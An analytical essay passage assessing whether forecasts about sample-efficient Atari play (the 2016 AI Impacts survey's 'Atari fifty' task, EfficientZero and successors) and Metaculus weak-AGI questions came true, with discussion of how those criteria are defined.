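AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes a survey that Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran with three other researchers. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people replied, about a fifth of those contacted. One task in the survey was "Atari fifty", which required outperforming human novices in half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, without game-specific knowledge. At the time, DQN already beat professional testers in 47% of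 games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

Respondents gave the task a 50% chance of becoming feasible within five years (by 2021). When the researchers framed the question differently, the answers implied a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years.

EfficientZero appeared in 2021, but its two hours are almost six times the limit. At 15 steps per second, 20 minutes is 18,000 steps. A commenter assumed a straight learning curve and estimated that EfficientZero would have about 0.3 times the tester's score by then, which might be enough to beat a novice. The estimate uses the mean, which a few very high scores inflate. With the median, the same method gives

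116% × 18,000 / 100,000 ≈ 21%.

The survey doesn't seem to define "novice", and whether 21% is enough depends on that definition. In Tsividis and colleagues' experiment, people's first games of Frostbite averaged about 7% on this scale, but most players needed less than 15 minutes to approach the tester's level in three of the four games. An agent at 21% would therefore beat a typical beginner in a first game but lose to one who had practised for 20 minutes.

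"Half of Atari games" is just as unclear. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of 26 games after two hours, slightly more than half. Winning half of the full set of 57 would require 29 wins, more than the 26 games in its test.

*Atari early* (Grace, 2020) also quotes the survey's definition of a "feasible" task as one that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do in less than a year if it chose to. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone demonstrating the task. It may have come true on time under a generous reading, but EfficientZero's published results don't establish that it did.

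The same survey asked when a system would beat professional testers in all Atari games, with no limit on play. Grace concluded in April 2020 that Agent57 had probably done so, earlier than respondents had expected. Developers could reach this goal by training on more play, and the largest training runs that year used as many as 90 billion frames per game. They could not do the same for Atari fifty because it limits play.

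### A forecaster who graded himself wrong

The primer on EfficientZero predicted that others would quickly surpass the agent's sample efficiency, by at least 25% after about six months and at least 100% after about 24 months. It also predicted that researchers would move from single games to systems that handle many tasks, since little room remained for another 500-fold saving on Atari.

A little over a year later, he graded the first prediction as wrong. EfficientZero still held the record on Atari 100k, so the 25% gain had not happened, though the 24 months were not yet over. He thought the second prediction was probably right, citing DreamerV3, which did well on several benchmarks, and Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many kinds of task. He still believed that large gains were possible without fundamental new ideas, but accepted that this was a subjective judgement.

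Later results did not fulfill the first prediction. In 2023, BBF had a higher mean than EfficientZero but a lower median. EfficientZero V2 had a higher mean and median than the original in 2024, after the 24 months had passed. Its median was 11% to 18% higher, depending on which edition of the EfficientZero paper is used for comparison. If scores grow with frames^0.56, as in the rough curve for MuZero, this means sample efficiency improved by about 20% to 34%, far below the predicted 100%.

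The forecast allowed for gains that companies kept private, so nobody can prove it entirely wrong. It is more likely, though, that researchers lost interest in this benchmark, which the author had expected to happen only after another round of easy gains.

According to another forum post from around the same time, if something like EfficientZero saved as many samples on large tasks such as StarCraft and Minecraft within 18 months as it had on Atari, this would further weaken the case for long AGI timelines. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft within that period, but this only partly met the condition, because DreamerV3 came from a different family of agents and its success did not establish a saving comparable to the one on Atari.

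### Were language models a distraction?

One commenter in the 2021 forum discussion wrote that progress in model-based reinforcement learning was far more relevant to AGI than progress in language. The commenter thought the focus on language models had probably delayed AGI by distracting researchers for a couple of years, and predicted that researchers would quickly overcome the remaining obstacles once they turned to reinforcement learning.

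Reinforcement learning became central to training the leading models in 2025, but researchers applied it to models that had first learned from text. The June 2026 essay points out that this reinforcement learning is also model-free. The leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 all came from systems that first learned from text.

Later results count against the claim that language models were a distraction. The commenter was closer to the truth about planning. Astra and the Schema harness both do well on unfamiliar games by writing a model of the rules and searching in it, though training on text gave them the ability to write that model. Nobody knows how far model-based learning would have come by now with the money that went into language models.

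### The Metaculus question and its limit on play

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. An early version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one unified system to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous sentences, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the game Montezuma's Revenge.

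The last criterion does limit the amount of play, requiring the system to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours in real time, using only the screen and the standard controls. At 15 steps per second, 100 hours is 5.4 million steps, or 54 times the Atari 100k budget. That is a lot of play for a low-data agent, but MuZero had far more and never scored in this game. Agent57 beat the human baseline in the game in 2020, so the difficulty lies in the limit on play and the requirement to explore every room.

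Forecasts have moved much earlier since 2021, when Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a prediction of 2036. By August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, with half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. By October 2025, the forecast on the same question was 17 October 2027, about six months later than in August.

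These dates are for a single system that meets all four requirements, so they aren't forecasts of sample efficiency alone. In 2026 Blockchain News described game-playing as the remaining gap, but a short item on a cryptocurrency site is weak evidence. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), focuses on learning speed by allowing less than 30 minutes of play. Its median forecast at one point was 29 January 2026, but only 61 people had made forecasts, compared with 1,674 for the broader question in August 2025.

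The 100-hour limit covers play but not what a system has read about the game, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2020. The criteria allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data but don't restrict material about Montezuma's Revenge, so a text-trained model may have seen maps and complete walkthroughs. Even Frostbite's short manual raised people's first scores fivefold in Tsividis and colleagues' experiment, and a walkthrough contains far more help. If a system that knew the map reached all 24 rooms in an afternoon, it would meet the time limit but show little about how fast it learns. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses would settle a disputed case by majority vote.
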